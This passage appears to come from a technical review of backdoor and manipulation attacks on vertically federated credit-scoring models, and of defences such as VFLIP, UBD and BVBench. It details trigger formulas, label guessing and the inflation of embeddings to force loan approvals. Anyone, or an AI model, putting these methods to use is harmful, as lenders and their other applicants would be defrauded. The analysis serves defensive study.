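For the "repaid" target, guessing one defaulter per batch of 256 was enough on Zhongyuan, and guessing ten per batch of 1,024 was enough on LendingClub. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time on Zhongyuan when the firm used 50 supposed defaulters per batch, at least a few of whom must have been good borrowers because an average batch had only 43 defaulters. The "default" target required more guessed labels.

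The choice of pass mattered less. For "repaid", the attack worked at almost any point in training. Near the end, its success rate on LendingClub was about 5 percentage points below its best for "repaid" and 20 points below for "default". Chen and colleagues suggest that by then the gradients were too small to improve the trigger much.

### Did UAB plant anything?

During the attack pass, the firm adds the trigger to every customer's data, so the trigger gives the model no information about who repaid. The lower level of the objective also works against the firm, because it trains the model to predict correctly despite the shift. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles adversarial training, in which developers train a model on manipulated inputs to make it resistant to them. That is one reason they limit the attack to a single pass.

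UAB's success must therefore come largely from how δ is calculated. This makes it look less like a planted rule and more like an adversarial input, which exploits a weakness that an honestly trained model would also have.

The design of the joint model makes such a weakness likely. The top model in these experiments is a single linear layer, so it computes the score by adding separate contributions from the lender's embedding and the firm's embedding. If the lender's data contributes +2 and the firm's contributes nothing, the predicted probability of default is 88%. If the firm's contributes −6 instead, the total is −4 and the probability falls to 1.8%. A partner that can make its contribution large enough can override the lender's without planting a backdoor.

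Two other results fit this explanation. When every test record carried the trigger for "repaid", the model classified nearly all of them as good borrowers, but its AUC was still 0.725 on LendingClub and 0.769 on Zhongyuan. It ranked applicants partly by risk, as it would if the trigger mostly added a constant to every score.

The other result comes from an attack that Chen and colleagues included for comparison, which alters the partner's embeddings only at decision time. It made the untampered LendingClub model classify 87.35% of good borrowers as defaulters. They report a success rate of only 1.65% for the same attack when the target was "repaid", but this seems to be a scoring problem. The robustness rate was 98.35% for the "default" target and 12.65% for "repaid", and each is exactly 100% minus the success rate for the opposite target. The numbers would come out this way if the researchers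 had run one attack that pushed applicants towards "default" and scored it against both targets. The comparison therefore doesn't show that attacks at decision time are weak.

As evidence that UAB changes the model, Chen and colleagues cite what they call significant differences in AUC and F1 between the attacked and untampered models. On LendingClub, however, AUC rose from 96.24% to 96.26%, with a standard deviation across runs of about 0.2 points. On Zhongyuan, F1 rose by about 2 points, with a standard deviation of about 5.

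A direct test would be to add the finished trigger to records and run them through an honestly trained model. If the trigger worked equally well there, the attack pass would have served only to calculate it. Chen and colleagues don't report this test. Their "no attack" rows use records without a trigger, so they don't show whether the trigger works on an honestly trained model.

### An "honest-but-curious" attacker that alters its data

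Chen and colleagues describe the UAB attacker as honest but curious, which normally means a participant who carries out every step correctly but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives. Inferring labels from gradients fits that description, but most researchers would call an attacker who also adds a trigger to every training record malicious.

The description is accurate only in that the firm sends embeddings and receives gradients in the right format and order. Xuan and colleagues similarly claim that their attacker strictly follows the protocol, although it swaps customers' data. In both cases, the protocol covers the messages but can't guarantee that the underlying data is true.

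A lender that relied on the term could choose the wrong protection. Encryption limits what a curious partner can learn, but it doesn't stop that partner from supplying false data. To detect false data, someone would have to compare the firm's training inputs with its original purchase records.

UAB's other assumptions are easier to accept. It assumes the firm has no labelled examples, which is less knowledge than most vertical attacks require. However, the firm's method of guessing labels works only if the classes differ in size.

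### UAB against four defences

UAB uses the returned gradients to guess labels and to calculate the trigger, so Chen and colleagues tested three ways of adding noise to those gradients: equal noise in every direction, max_norm and Marvell. They also tested CoPur, which is meant to separate clean features from corrupted ones. The table shows attack success rates.

| Defence | LendingClub, "repaid" | LendingClub, "default" | Zhongyuan, "repaid" | Zhongyuan, "default" |
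|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.3% | 100% | 89.7% |
| Equal noise | 72.8% | 55.6% | 100% | 35.8% |
| max_norm | 12.6% | 26.5% | 42.8% | 45.4% |
| Marvell | 45.4% | 0.04% | 76.1% | 28.8% |
| CoPur | 97.4% | 100% | 96.9% | 86.1% |
| *No attack or defence* | *32.2%* | *0.04%* | *66.4%* | *6.5%* |

For the "repaid" target, max_norm brought the success rate below the model's ordinary error rate on both datasets. Marvell made the trigger useless for "default" on LendingClub. But results varied widely between runs. For example, Marvell's 45.4% has a standard deviation of 31.5 points, so the defence probably failed in some runs and worked well in others.

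Chen and colleagues consider max_norm only a partial defence because the robustness rate on LendingClub fell to 57.4% for the "repaid" target, which they interpret as a loss of accuracy on good borrowers. But the robustness rate counts only records that carry the trigger. On ordinary records, the AUC was 0.965, slightly higher than without the defence. The trigger was making the model reject good applicants whom the firm wanted approved, which is more a problem for the attacker than for the lender.

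### Triggers in the partner's data

Two separate attacks from 2023 are called BadVFL. Like UAB, they put the trigger in the partner's data before the bottom model processes it, but they poison only selected customers. They also remove the ordinary data that the model would otherwise use to predict the label, so that it relies more on the trigger.

*BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) assumes that the partner has some labelled examples and can infer the other labels from them. According to the summary in *VFLIP* (2024), a defence paper, the partner then picks a customer with the target label, replaces that customer's data with data from someone in another class, and adds the trigger. In lending, the payments firm would take a defaulter's spending record, add the trigger, and submit it under the identifier of a customer who repaid.

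The firm has paired a defaulter's data with the label "repaid" without changing any label. For the firm's half of the record, this has almost the same effect as relabelling the defaulter. The lender's half is still the good borrower's application form, so the model can partly predict the label without the trigger.

Naseri and colleagues also want the triggered record to resemble the target class once the bottom model has processed it. They write this as:

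min Σ ‖f_P(x_s + δ) − f_P(x_t)‖², with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x_s is a record from the class the attacker wants misclassified, and x_t is one from the target class. The closer their embeddings are, the harder it is for the top model to distinguish them.

The paper's only tabular test used the Criteo advertising data. The partner had 100 labelled examples, and the trigger set half of its numeric features to a fixed value outside their usual range. In the main test, the attack began after 70 of 100 rounds, because the partner guessed labels poorly before then and the model needed enough remaining rounds to learn the trigger. With 10% poisoning, the attack succeeded 79% of the time, and overall accuracy fell from 71% to 67%. With 1% poisoning, it succeeded 58% of the time, and accuracy was 74%. Part of that 58% would be ordinary error, since the model is wrong about 29% of the time without any trigger.

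Naseri and colleagues also split a trigger on photographs between two of ten partners. The attack succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with 77.1% when one partner had the whole trigger. Collusion therefore made almost no difference, although this comparison can't separate the effect of adding a second attacker from the effect of splitting the trigger.

The BadVFL attack by Xuan and colleagues needs only one customer known to have the target label. The partner finds other customers who seem to have the same label, replaces their data with that of random customers from the same batch, and adds the trigger. The replaced records have little in common except the trigger and the label, so training pushes the model to connect the two.

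With 1% of records poisoned, this attack succeeded 93% to 99% of the time on three image datasets and one dataset of film reviews. The gradient-replacement attack that Chen and colleagues also tested succeeded 19% to 99% of the time on the same data. Xuan and colleagues didn't test financial records, where swapping customers could work differently. If the payments firm's data is a weak predictor of default, swapping in a stranger's spending record would remove little useful information, and the application form would still explain most labels.

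### Triggers in the embedding

The firm can also leave its customer data alone and alter the embedding before sending it. VILLAIN, the attack by Bai and colleagues, adds a fixed pattern to the embeddings of customers who seem to have the target label:

ê_P = f_P(x_P) + M ⊗ (β · Δ)

M selects the positions in the embedding that vary most between customers. Δ is a repeating pattern of two positive values followed by two negative ones, each as large as the average standard deviation at those positions. The factor β sets the strength, and ⊗ means multiplying the lists number by number. If the average standard deviation is 0.5 and β is 0.4, the trigger adds 0.2, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.2 to the first four selected numbers.

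Before the attack, the partner trains its bottom model with larger steps, which makes the top model depend more on the partner's embeddings. During the attack, it varies the trigger slightly so that the model learns a general response instead of one tied to an exact pattern.

Bai and colleagues tested VILLAIN on Give-me-some-credit and on a bank marketing dataset. Two participants each held half the columns, and the attacker poisoned 1% of records. They also combined the same kind of trigger with other ways of inferring labels. In the table, "correct labels" is the share of customers the method assigned to the target class who belonged to it.

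| Label inference | Credit: correct labels | Credit: attack success | Marketing: correct labels | Marketing: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ExPLoit*, adapted | 55.8% | 17.9% | 46.2% | 14.4% |
| Model completion | 77.7% | 100% | 92.1% | 90.3% |
| VILLAIN's own method | 95.2% | 100% | 94.1% | 97.8% |

These results are the best evidence that a clean-label attack can plant a real backdoor in a financial model. When the label guesses were little better than chance, the trigger succeeded only 17.9% of the time. The credit model was right about 78% of the time, so its ordinary errors could explain that rate. The same kind of trigger succeeded every time when the guesses were good. The trigger alone wasn't enough, so the model must have learned the response from the poisoned customers.

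The credit test may also apply to a lender that balances its classes. Always predicting repayment would be right more than 90% of the time on the full Give-me-some-credit data, so an accuracy of 78% suggests that Bai and colleagues balanced the classes first. VILLAIN starts from one known customer with the target label and tests whether that customer's embedding can replace another's without making the returned gradient much larger. It doesn't depend on the class imbalance that UAB exploits.

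The attack becomes less effective as the number of participants grows. On the credit data, its success rate fell from 100% with two participants to 92.1% with three, 89.6% with four and 66.2% with six. A lender that buys data from several firms would therefore be less exposed to any one of them, as long as the firms don't collude.

Bai and colleagues also tried triggers in the partner's input data. Changing a single column was enough for a success rate of 100% on the credit data and 98.7% on the marketing data. Neither trigger position therefore has a clear advantage in success rate on financial records. The position has more effect on who can carry out the attack and what evidence it leaves.

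An employee who can edit the payments firm's database could plant an input trigger without touching the software that trains the model. If the trigger were a pattern of purchases, an applicant could activate it by making those purchases, with no further help from inside the firm. An embedding trigger requires control of the system that sends the embeddings, both during training and whenever an applicant needs approval. But it never appears in the customer records, so to find it, an auditor would have to recalculate the embeddings from those records and compare them with the ones the lender received.

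### An attack that leaves training alone

Liu, Lou and colleagues argue that a partner has no need to plant a trigger, because it supplies an embedding for every decision anyway. In their attack, the firm trains honestly and keeps a copy of its embeddings. It uses a few labelled examples to work out which clusters of embeddings belong to which class, then calculates the average embedding of the target class, ē_τ. When it wants an applicant approved, it replaces that person's embedding with:

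e* = η · ē_τ + noise

The factor η enlarges the false embedding so that it can outweigh the other partners' contributions. In effect, the firm sends an exaggerated version of a typical good borrower's embedding.

This attacker is honest but curious during training and becomes malicious only at decision time. The trained model is the same one honest participants would have produced, so the attack can't reduce accuracy on ordinary applicants.

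Liu, Lou and colleagues report that their attack was 2 to 50 times as successful as three attacks that use triggers, including VILLAIN and the BadVFL attack by Naseri and colleagues. That gap comes from the image datasets. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with four passive parties, Liu, Lou and colleagues' attack succeeded 85% of the time, while the other three succeeded less than 10% of the time. On Criteo, the only tabular dataset, all four attacks succeeded at least 99.9% of the time.

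Poor label inference probably explains much of the gap on images. All four attacks identified only about 21% of labels correctly on the photographs. In Bai and colleagues' own tests with four participants, VILLAIN inferred 91% of labels correctly and succeeded 98.6% of the time. An attack that poisons selected customers is much less effective when it selects the wrong ones, whereas an average embedding is less sensitive to such mistakes.

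The setup also favours an attacker that is the only passive party. The active party in these experiments has labels but no data of its own, so a lone passive party supplies the model's entire input, and the attack's 100% success rate in that case is unsurprising. A lender with its own application data is closer to the test with two passive parties, where the attack succeeded 97% of the time on handwritten digits and 94% on CINIC-10 photographs. With 32 parties, success on the photographs fell to 54%.

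The attack seems to depend heavily on the size of the false embedding, at least on simple data. When the active party replaced any embedding larger than the largest it had seen from that partner in training, the attack's success rate on digits fell from 94% to less than 0.1%. On CINIC-10, where honest embeddings vary more, it fell only from 89% to 63%.

Liu, Lou and colleagues call one version of their attack "dirty-label" and another "clean-label", but neither changes a training label, so both would be clean-label in the usual sense. Their terms describe which applicants the firm targets at decision time. In the "dirty-label" version, the firm replaces the embedding of any applicant it wants. In the "clean-label" version, it first estimates each applicant's class and replaces only the embeddings of those who seem to belong to a chosen class, such as likely defaulters.

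This attack is a backdoor under some definitions but not others. For the lender, it has the same effect as a backdoor, since the partner can get a chosen decision on demand while the model behaves normally for everyone else. The partner also relies on what it learned during training. But if a backdoor is behaviour that someone planted in training, this attack doesn't qualify, because the model contains nothing that honest training wouldn't have put there. It is better described as an adversarial input from a partner with inside knowledge.

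VILLAIN leaves a learned response in the model, so removing that response could stop the attack. The triggerless attack leaves nothing to repair, and retraining with the same partner would produce the same weakness. It is unclear which group UAB belongs in until someone tests its trigger on an honestly trained model. If the trigger works there too, the lender's main protection would be to check each embedding as it arrives.

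## Detecting manipulated embeddings, and how vertical attacks and defences compare

A lender that checks embeddings as they arrive can see more than any of its partners, because it receives every party's embedding for every customer and each partner sees only its own. It can also store the embeddings from training with the true labels and the model's predictions.

The lender can run a simple check on each party's embeddings separately. If the payments firm sends an embedding much larger than any it sent in training, something may be wrong. The lender can also compare embeddings across parties. Suppose an applicant's form, phone records and energy bills all resemble those of past defaulters, but the payments firm's embedding looks like a good borrower's. The lender might then want to know why that embedding differs from the others.

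Comparing embeddings in vertical training is harder than comparing updates in horizontal training. Banks training horizontally all update the same parameters, so the coordinator can measure the distance between any two updates. In vertical training, the parties' embeddings come from different data and different bottom models, and numbers in the same position don't correspond, so a defence first has to learn which embeddings normally occur together.

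Disagreement isn't proof of an attack, either. The lender pays for spending data because it sometimes contradicts the application form. The data should help applicants with steady spending but almost no credit history, and their embeddings may disagree too.

### VFLIP: predicting one embedding from the others

*VFLIP* exploits a side effect of clean-label attacks. During training, the payments firm puts its trigger only on customers who seem to have repaid, so triggered embeddings are paired with good borrowers' application forms. At decision time, the firm uses the trigger for applicants the lender would otherwise refuse, so the triggered embedding is paired with a poor application form, a combination that rarely or never occurred in training.

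To recognise such combinations, the lender uses the embeddings from the last pass through the training data to train a masked autoencoder, a neural network that fills in missing parts of its input. The network alternates between reconstructing one party's embedding from all the others and reconstructing it from just one other party's.

When a new applicant arrives, the network predicts party i's embedding from party j's alone. The anomaly score is the distance between this prediction and the embedding h_i that party i really sent:

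s(j→i) = ‖ĥ(j→i) − h_i‖

Party j in effect votes against party i if the score is more than ρ standard deviations above the average of party i's scores in training, with ρ usually set to 2. VFLIP removes an embedding if more than half the participants vote against it. It then uses the autoencoder to rebuild all the embeddings from the remaining ones, and the top model makes its decision from these.

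Suppose the lender has three partners: the payments firm, a phone company and an energy supplier. For one applicant, the payments firm sends (−2.0, 1.6). The network makes these predictions:

| Predicted from | Expected embedding | Distance from (−2.0, 1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | (1.0, 0.2) | 3.31 |
| Phone company | (0.8, 0.4) | 3.05 |
| Energy supplier | (1.1, 0.1) | 3.44 |

If the scores in training averaged 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the threshold is 1.7. All three votes go against the payments firm, and three is more than half of four, so VFLIP discards the embedding.

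The VFLIP study includes a two-class financial dataset, Bank Marketing. The table shows averages over five runs for VILLAIN and for the BadVFL attack by Xuan and colleagues.

| Attackers | Attack | Success, no defence | Success, VFLIP | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, VFLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of four, labels inferred | BadVFL | 26.9% | 10.5% | 93.7% | 90.4% |
| One of four, labels inferred | VILLAIN | 46.0% | 5.6% | 94.4% | 91.1% |
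| One of four, labels known | BadVFL | 92.1% | 12.5% | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| One of four, labels known | VILLAIN | 99.98% | 9.4% | 93.7% | 90.9% |
| Three of eight, labels known | BadVFL | 99.98% | 17.7% | 93.5% | 91.0% |
| Three of eight, labels known | VILLAIN | 100% | 17.1% | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Attackers who knew the labels also had a larger poisoning budget, 50% instead of 10%, so their higher success rates aren't due to knowing the labels alone. Removing neurons from the top model, a common repair for other neural networks, left VILLAIN's success rate at 99.9% in the test with one attacker who knew the labels.

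VFLIP lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points. The study doesn't report accuracy by class, so the loss could be much larger for the smaller class. The study also tested attackers who knew how VFLIP worked and adapted their attacks to it. These attacks succeeded only slightly more often, and the changes weakened the backdoor.

### Too few parties to vote

VFLIP's voting rule requires more than one vote to flag an embedding, but with only two participants, each embedding can receive at most one. As printed, the rule could therefore never flag the payments firm if it were the lender's only partner. *Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes the two-party setting as one of the most common uses of vertical training.

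With three or four participants, an embedding is flagged as manipulated only if the votes against it are unanimous. With eight participants, three of them attackers, it takes five votes. If the attackers' embeddings don't produce votes against one another, all five honest parties' embeddings must produce votes against an attacker's embedding for it to be flagged.

A lender with one partner could change the rule and act on its own vote alone. But this works only if the application form predicts the customer's spending data fairly well, and the better the prediction, the less new information the lender gets from the payments firm. A lender that buys spending data because its own records contain little information about an applicant will find it hard to tell a false embedding from an unusual one.

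### VFLMonitor and GBD

VFLMonitor also compares parties, but it uses predicted classes instead of reconstructed embeddings. According to Zhao and colleagues, it detects attacks using the k most likely classes for each party. The choice of k greatly affects how many attacks it catches and how many honest records it flags, and a lender can't tune k without examples of attacks.

A credit model with two classes avoids this difficulty because k can only usefully be 1. (With k = 2, the two most likely classes would always be "repaid" and "default".) The check then tests whether the parties' data point to the same outcome, so genuine conflicts between the application form and the spending data would often cause false alarms.

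General backdoor detection (GBD) examines how the trained model responds to each record at decision time. In *General test-time backdoor detection in split neural network-based vertical federated learning*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate two scores, class activation probability and class activation contribution, and use them to estimate how likely a record is to carry a trigger. The estimate is based on how backdoored records relate to the target label and how differently the model responds to clean records. Yuan and colleagues report high detection accuracy on tabular and image data.

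VFLIP and GBD work at decision time, so they could in principle also catch a partner that trained honestly and later began sending false embeddings. This may be difficult in practice. Liu, Lou and colleagues report that eight existing defences had little effect on their triggerless attack, though they note that existing defences mainly target training.

### UBD: estimating the trigger from stored embeddings

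Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2025) propose Universal Backdoor Defense (UBD) in *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning*. UBD runs after training and before the lender puts the model into use. It uses the embeddings that the lender stored during training and a small set of validation records assumed to be clean. Three of the researchers also designed the UAB attack.

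UBD doesn't know the target label, so it tries each class in turn. For "repaid", it goes through these steps:

1. It selects the training customers whose true label is "repaid" and whom the model also predicts will repay.
2. It divides their embeddings into two clusters and treats the smaller one as poisoned, on the assumption that an attacker poisons only a minority of records.
3. It estimates the trigger as the difference between that cluster's average embedding and the average for clean customers who repaid: δ̂ = average(suspect cluster) − average(clean "repaid" records).
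4. It adds δ̂ to the clean defaulters' embeddings and counts how many the model now classifies as "repaid".

UBD takes the class with the highest count as the target. It then retrains the top model on the validation records, with and without the estimated trigger, so that the model gives the correct label in both cases. An extra term in the loss keeps the model's internal averages and variances close to their values from the original training.

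In two-party tests, this reduced VILLAIN's success rate from 99.99% to 2.2% on NUS-WIDE, a collection of web images and their tags, and accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point. Some of the benefit may come from retraining on clean data rather than from accurate detection. On CINIC-10 photographs, the clusters identified VILLAIN's poisoned records little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54, yet the attack's success rate still fell from 99.9% to 5.7%.

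UBD always produces two clusters and picks a target, even if nobody has attacked. The smaller cluster of good borrowers might be students or self-employed people instead of poisoned records. UBD also needs the payments firm to supply clean embeddings for the validation customers, 5% of the training data. The lender can verify those customers' labels but not what the firm did to their embeddings.

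### Noise, pruning, normalisation and dropout

Four simpler measures don't try to identify an attacker. Two of them, adding noise to the returned gradients and keeping only their larger values, are also used to protect labels.

The other two change the embeddings that the lender receives:

- Embedding normalisation brings embeddings to a common scale. If a partner sends (6, 8) where an honest embedding would be about (0.6, 0.8), rescaling both to a size of 1 makes them identical. It removes any advantage from sending a larger embedding, but a trigger can still change the direction.
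- Embedding dropout randomly leaves out parts of the embeddings during training, so that the top model can't rely too heavily on one signal.

All four defences work with a single partner and need no clean reference data, but the lender still has to choose their strength. Gradients vary in size between datasets, so noise that hides labels on one may fail to hide them on another, or may stop the model from learning.

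### Nine attacks and eight defences in one setting

Published results for vertical attacks are hard to compare because researchers used different networks, optimisers and learning rates. Results for horizontal attacks had the same problem before BackFed. In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues released BVBench, a benchmark that runs nine attacks and eight defences in the same vertical system. The defences are VFLIP, VFLMonitor, UBD, GBD and the four simpler measures.

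BVBench uses five datasets whose columns or images divide naturally between parties, plus CIFAR-10 for comparison with earlier work. Every model trains for 50 passes with the same optimiser and learning rate. For most methods, Zhao and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, and reused the CIFAR-10 settings for new datasets those papers didn't cover.

None of the datasets is financial. The closest to a credit decision is BVBench's NUSWIDE, a version of NUS-WIDE with 269,648 records, five parties and two classes. BVBench also covers only neural networks, not scorecards or tree models.

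Zhao and colleagues' strict standard requires an attacker to start without knowing what the classes mean, how many there are or which customers belong to the target class. None of the nine attacks meets it, because each assumes some of this knowledge.

Zhao and colleagues also say that a feasible attack would require the attacker to group similar customers without knowing their labels, plant a different trigger for each group, and work out what each trigger does by watching the deployed model's decisions.

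The defender likewise shouldn't need embeddings that it knows are clean, or facts about the attack such as the number of attackers. Zhao and colleagues find that all four specialised defences fail this test. That seems fair for UBD, which requires clean validation data, but is less clear for VFLIP, whose autoencoder trains on embeddings that may include poisoned ones. VFLIP makes a weaker assumption, that the attacker has kept the trigger away from most customers outside the target class.

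### Would a lending partner know the task?

Zhao and colleagues illustrate vertical training with an insurer that asks a wearable-device company and a healthcare centre for data on its applicants. The device company would almost certainly guess that the insurer is assessing risk, just as the payments firm would probably learn the purpose of the credit model from its contract.

The missing details are also easier to guess in lending, because a credit model usually has only two classes. A partner in an 18-class task might not know how many classes exist or which one to target.

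Several attacks require knowing that one particular customer has repaid a loan. The firm could find such a customer without the lender's help if, for instance, one of its own employees had repaid a loan from the same lender.

The BVBench tests in which attackers had the knowledge their methods require are therefore the more relevant ones for a lender.

### How often the attacks succeeded

BVBench measures attack success differently from most studies. It calculates the share of each class that receives the target label when the trigger is present, then averages those shares over all C classes:

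success = (1/C) Σ_c (share of class c that receives the target label)

The sum includes the target class. In a two-class task, a perfect model with a trigger that has no effect would score 50%, because it would give the target label to every record in the target class and none in the other. Zhao and colleagues also average over every possible choice of target. Each record gets exactly one label, so a trigger with no effect scores 1/C on average, however accurate the model is.

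The last row of the table gives this baseline. BackSplitVFL is the attack by He and colleagues. LMP, PMP and HijackVFL also alter embeddings, while LFBA and BAEVFL alter the partner's data.

| Attack | Trigger in | NUSWIDE | Vehicle | Satellite | PTB-XL | KUHAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMP | Embedding | 99.97% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 58.3% | 36.4% |
| BadVFL (Xuan and colleagues) | Data | 99.2% | 93.3% | 26.2% | 73.6% | 6.8% |
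| LFBA | Data | 98.4% | 95.1% | 21.1% | 78.4% | 7.9% |
| HijackVFL | Embedding | 96.3% | 89.6% | 38.9% | 28.8% | 7.8% |
| PMP | Embedding | 94.3% | 90.6% | 29.8% | 32.9% | 42.5% |
| BackSplitVFL | Embedding | 82.0% | 87.6% | 100% | 98.8% | 72.1% |
| BAEVFL | Data | 70.0% | 33.3% | 27.5% | 27.9% | 5.6% |
| VILLAIN | Embedding | 55.3% | 40.9% | 15.1% | 26.3% | 0.04% |
| BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | Data | 49.9% | 36.6% | 7.9% | 20.4% | 5.3% |
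| *No effect* | | *50%* | *33.3%* | *25%* | *20%* | *5.6%* |

No attack worked well everywhere. BackSplitVFL was the most consistent, but it assumes the attacker has several labelled examples from the target class. Some attacks also did visible damage. For example, VILLAIN lowered the model's average F1 score on KUHAR from 62.9% to 12.4%, a drop any lender would notice.

The two-class results are more worrying for lenders. On NUSWIDE, five of the nine attacks scored above 94%, although the attacker was one of five parties. A score of 94.3% means that at least 88.6% of the other class received the target label (2 × 94.3 − 100), even if every record in the target class kept its label. For LMP, the figure is at least 99.9%. None of the nine attacks moved the average F1 score more than half a percentage point from its normal 78.4%, so testing the model on ordinary records would not have revealed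 them.

A binary task may be easier to attack because the trigger only has to push a record across one boundary, but BVBench's results can't confirm this, since NUSWIDE also differs from the other datasets in size and type of data.

VILLAIN could still threaten lenders despite its poor results in BVBench. It scored 10.0% there on CIFAR-10, which is what a useless trigger would score with ten classes. In independent tests on the same photographs, the VFLIP study and Chen, Xiang and colleagues reported success rates between 87% and 99.8% for VILLAIN. Chen, Xiang and colleagues say they adjusted its settings to make it as effective as possible, so its failure in BVBench probably reflects the common settings used there. A real partner could adjust its own training and the strength of its trigger, though not the lender's settings.

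Zhao and colleagues also varied the conditions on single datasets:

- **Label quality.** On Vehicle, lowering the quality of LFBA's labels by 20% could reduce its success by more than 25%. On Satellite, LFBA failed even with perfect labels.
- **Target class.** On Satellite, almost every attack worked best when it targeted the largest class. In lending, the largest class is usually "repaid", which is the label a dishonest applicant wants.
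- **Timing.** BAEVFL's success on Vehicle fell from 100% to 0% between two consecutive passes through the data and was back at 100% two passes later. The lender decides when training stops, so an attacker couldn't count on a good moment.
- **Collusion.** On NUSWIDE, two attackers with the same target succeeded much more often than one. Attackers with different targets got in each other's way.

### Effective attacks were easy to detect

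BVBench also measures how much a triggered embedding stands out. The test is simple. It takes the largest number in the embedding by absolute value, r, and finds the share of training embeddings from the same party with a smaller one, F(r). The stealthiness score is:

S = min(1, 2(1 − F(r)))

An embedding at or below the median scores 1, and one that exceeds 99% of those from training scores 0.02.

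This score separated triggered from clean embeddings almost perfectly (AUC close to 1) when an attack had a high success rate, but the AUC was only about 0.6 to 0.7 when an attack succeeded less than 20% of the time. BackSplitVFL and VILLAIN both limit the size of their triggers to avoid detection, but the score still distinguished their embeddings from clean ones.

Zhao and colleagues ran two versions of the test, one that compares each record with others of its true class and one that ignores labels. The two versions' AUCs correlated at up to 0.98. A lender doesn't know whether a new applicant will repay, so it could only use the version that ignores labels.

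This check works even with a single partner, so it is more practical for many lenders than VFLIP's vote. But it wouldn't catch every attack. None of the nine attacks was designed to keep this score normal, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a future attack could be both effective and hard to detect. The size limit that stopped the triggerless attack on handwritten digits was much less effective on photographs.

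A detector with an AUC close to 1 can still raise many false alarms. Suppose the lender reviews every applicant whose embedding exceeds 99% of those from training. It would flag about 100 out of 10,000 honest applicants. If the payments firm used its trigger 20 times and the check caught every use, only one in six flagged applicants would be part of the attack. The lender might do better to look for a pattern, such as one partner whose embeddings keep exceeding the limit for applicants who later default.

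A lender can also check its partner's calculations. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning*, use trusted hardware, a protected part of a computer, to audit whether a partner ran its part of the model honestly. They report a 99.99% chance of detection once the partner has tampered with more than 5.4% of decisions. A partner that wants only a few loans approved would tamper far less often. If the lender checked decisions at random, a 99.99% chance of detection would take about 166 checks for a partner that alters 5.4% of decisions, but about 9,200 for one that alters 0.1%. Auditing the calculation also can't detect false purchase records in its input.

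### How well the defences worked

BVBench measures each defence by its average F1 score on ordinary records, the attack success rate, and the average F1 score on records that carry the trigger, which Zhao and colleagues call utility recovery. A defence that fully repaired the damage would have a utility recovery close to its F1 score on ordinary records. The table shows averages over all nine attacks and all target classes.

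| Defence | NUSWIDE: F1 | NUSWIDE: attack success | NUSWIDE: recovery | Vehicle: F1 | Vehicle: attack success | Vehicle: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 82.8% | 49.4% | 83.7% | 73.7% | 35.7% |
| VFLIP | 41.9% | 50.0% | 41.9% | 22.4% | 33.6% | 21.3% |
| VFLMonitor | 76.7% | 60.1% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 29.0% | 31.8% |
| UBD | 76.9% | 72.5% | 59.0% | 83.1% | 72.1% | 31.6% |
| GBD | 74.0% | 71.8% | 47.9% | 81.1% | 37.6% | 32.1% |
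| Gradient pruning | 78.7% | 79.1% | 53.2% | 84.7% | 67.3% | 39.7% |
| Gradient noise | 75.9% | 54.4% | 71.6% | 82.7% | 57.2% | 53.7% |
| Embedding normalisation | 76.7% | 54.0% | 68.3% | 84.7% | 73.8% | 42.5% |
| Embedding dropout | 78.7% | 78.4% | 54.8% | 84.6% | 75.4% | 42.0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that no defence kept the model accurate, stopped the attacks and restored correct predictions at the same time. On Vehicle, for example, GBD brought attack success close to the 33.3% baseline and kept most of the model's accuracy, but recovery of correct predictions was slightly worse than with no defence.

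The defences did better on NUSWIDE than this conclusion suggests. A trigger with no effect scores 50% there, so the undefended attacks added 32.8 points. Normalisation reduced that to 4.0 points, gradient noise to 4.4 and VFLMonitor to 10.1. None of the three lowered the ordinary F1 score by more than about two points, and VFLMonitor's recovery score was within four points of its ordinary score.

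A lender couldn't have known in advance which of these defences would work. On the Vehicle dataset, normalisation did not reduce attack success, and VFLMonitor cut the F1 score by more than 20 points. Gradient noise lowered the F1 score on PTB-XL, a medical dataset, from 41.9% to 14.2%.

VFLIP's results on NUSWIDE look like those of a model that gives every record the same label. Such a model would have an average attack success of exactly 50% and the same F1 score with and without the trigger, as VFLIP did. This could also explain why, on Satellite, VFLIP cut attack success below 10% for three target classes but raised it for the largest one. A credit model that failed this way might predict that every applicant will repay.

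Those results differ sharply from VFLIP's own study, which found only a small loss of accuracy on Bank Marketing. The same settings may not suit both datasets, and the number of parties may matter. Vehicle has two parties, so the printed voting rule could never flag an embedding, yet Zhao and colleagues report that VFLIP detected attacks well on that dataset. Either they used a different rule, or the published software doesn't match the paper.

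UBD also did much worse in BVBench, which averages over nine attacks, than in tests by Chen, Xiang and colleagues, which covered VILLAIN and one other attack. UBD estimates one fixed shift in the embeddings, which closely matches VILLAIN's trigger but may not match triggers that enter through the partner's data.

Collusion weakened the defences further. When two attackers shared a target, their success rate under most defences was close to the rate with no defence. *FILTER* (Hu, Chen and Wang) proposes a defence for another difficult case, an attacker who already knows the labels. That defence isn't among the eight in BVBench, and neither UAB nor the triggerless attack is among its nine attacks.

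Full recovery matters less to a lender than to a system that has to answer automatically, because the lender can refer a flagged applicant to a credit officer or use a model that relies only on the lender's own data. The lender therefore needs a defence that catches most triggered applicants without flagging too many honest ones. None of the detectors whose error rates Zhao and colleagues examined did this on every dataset.

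## Removing a backdoor from a trained model

If the ten banks discover that one of them has been sending poisoned updates, expelling it prevents new ones, but the planted rule remains in every bank's copy of the shared model. Honest training may gradually weaken the rule, but this can take hundreds of rounds. Nguyen and colleagues call defences that repair the model after training "post-aggregation" defences.

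Some repairs require the consortium to know who the attacker is. Others require only records that it trusts.

| Method | What the consortium needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | The attacker's identity | A full training run for every remaining bank |
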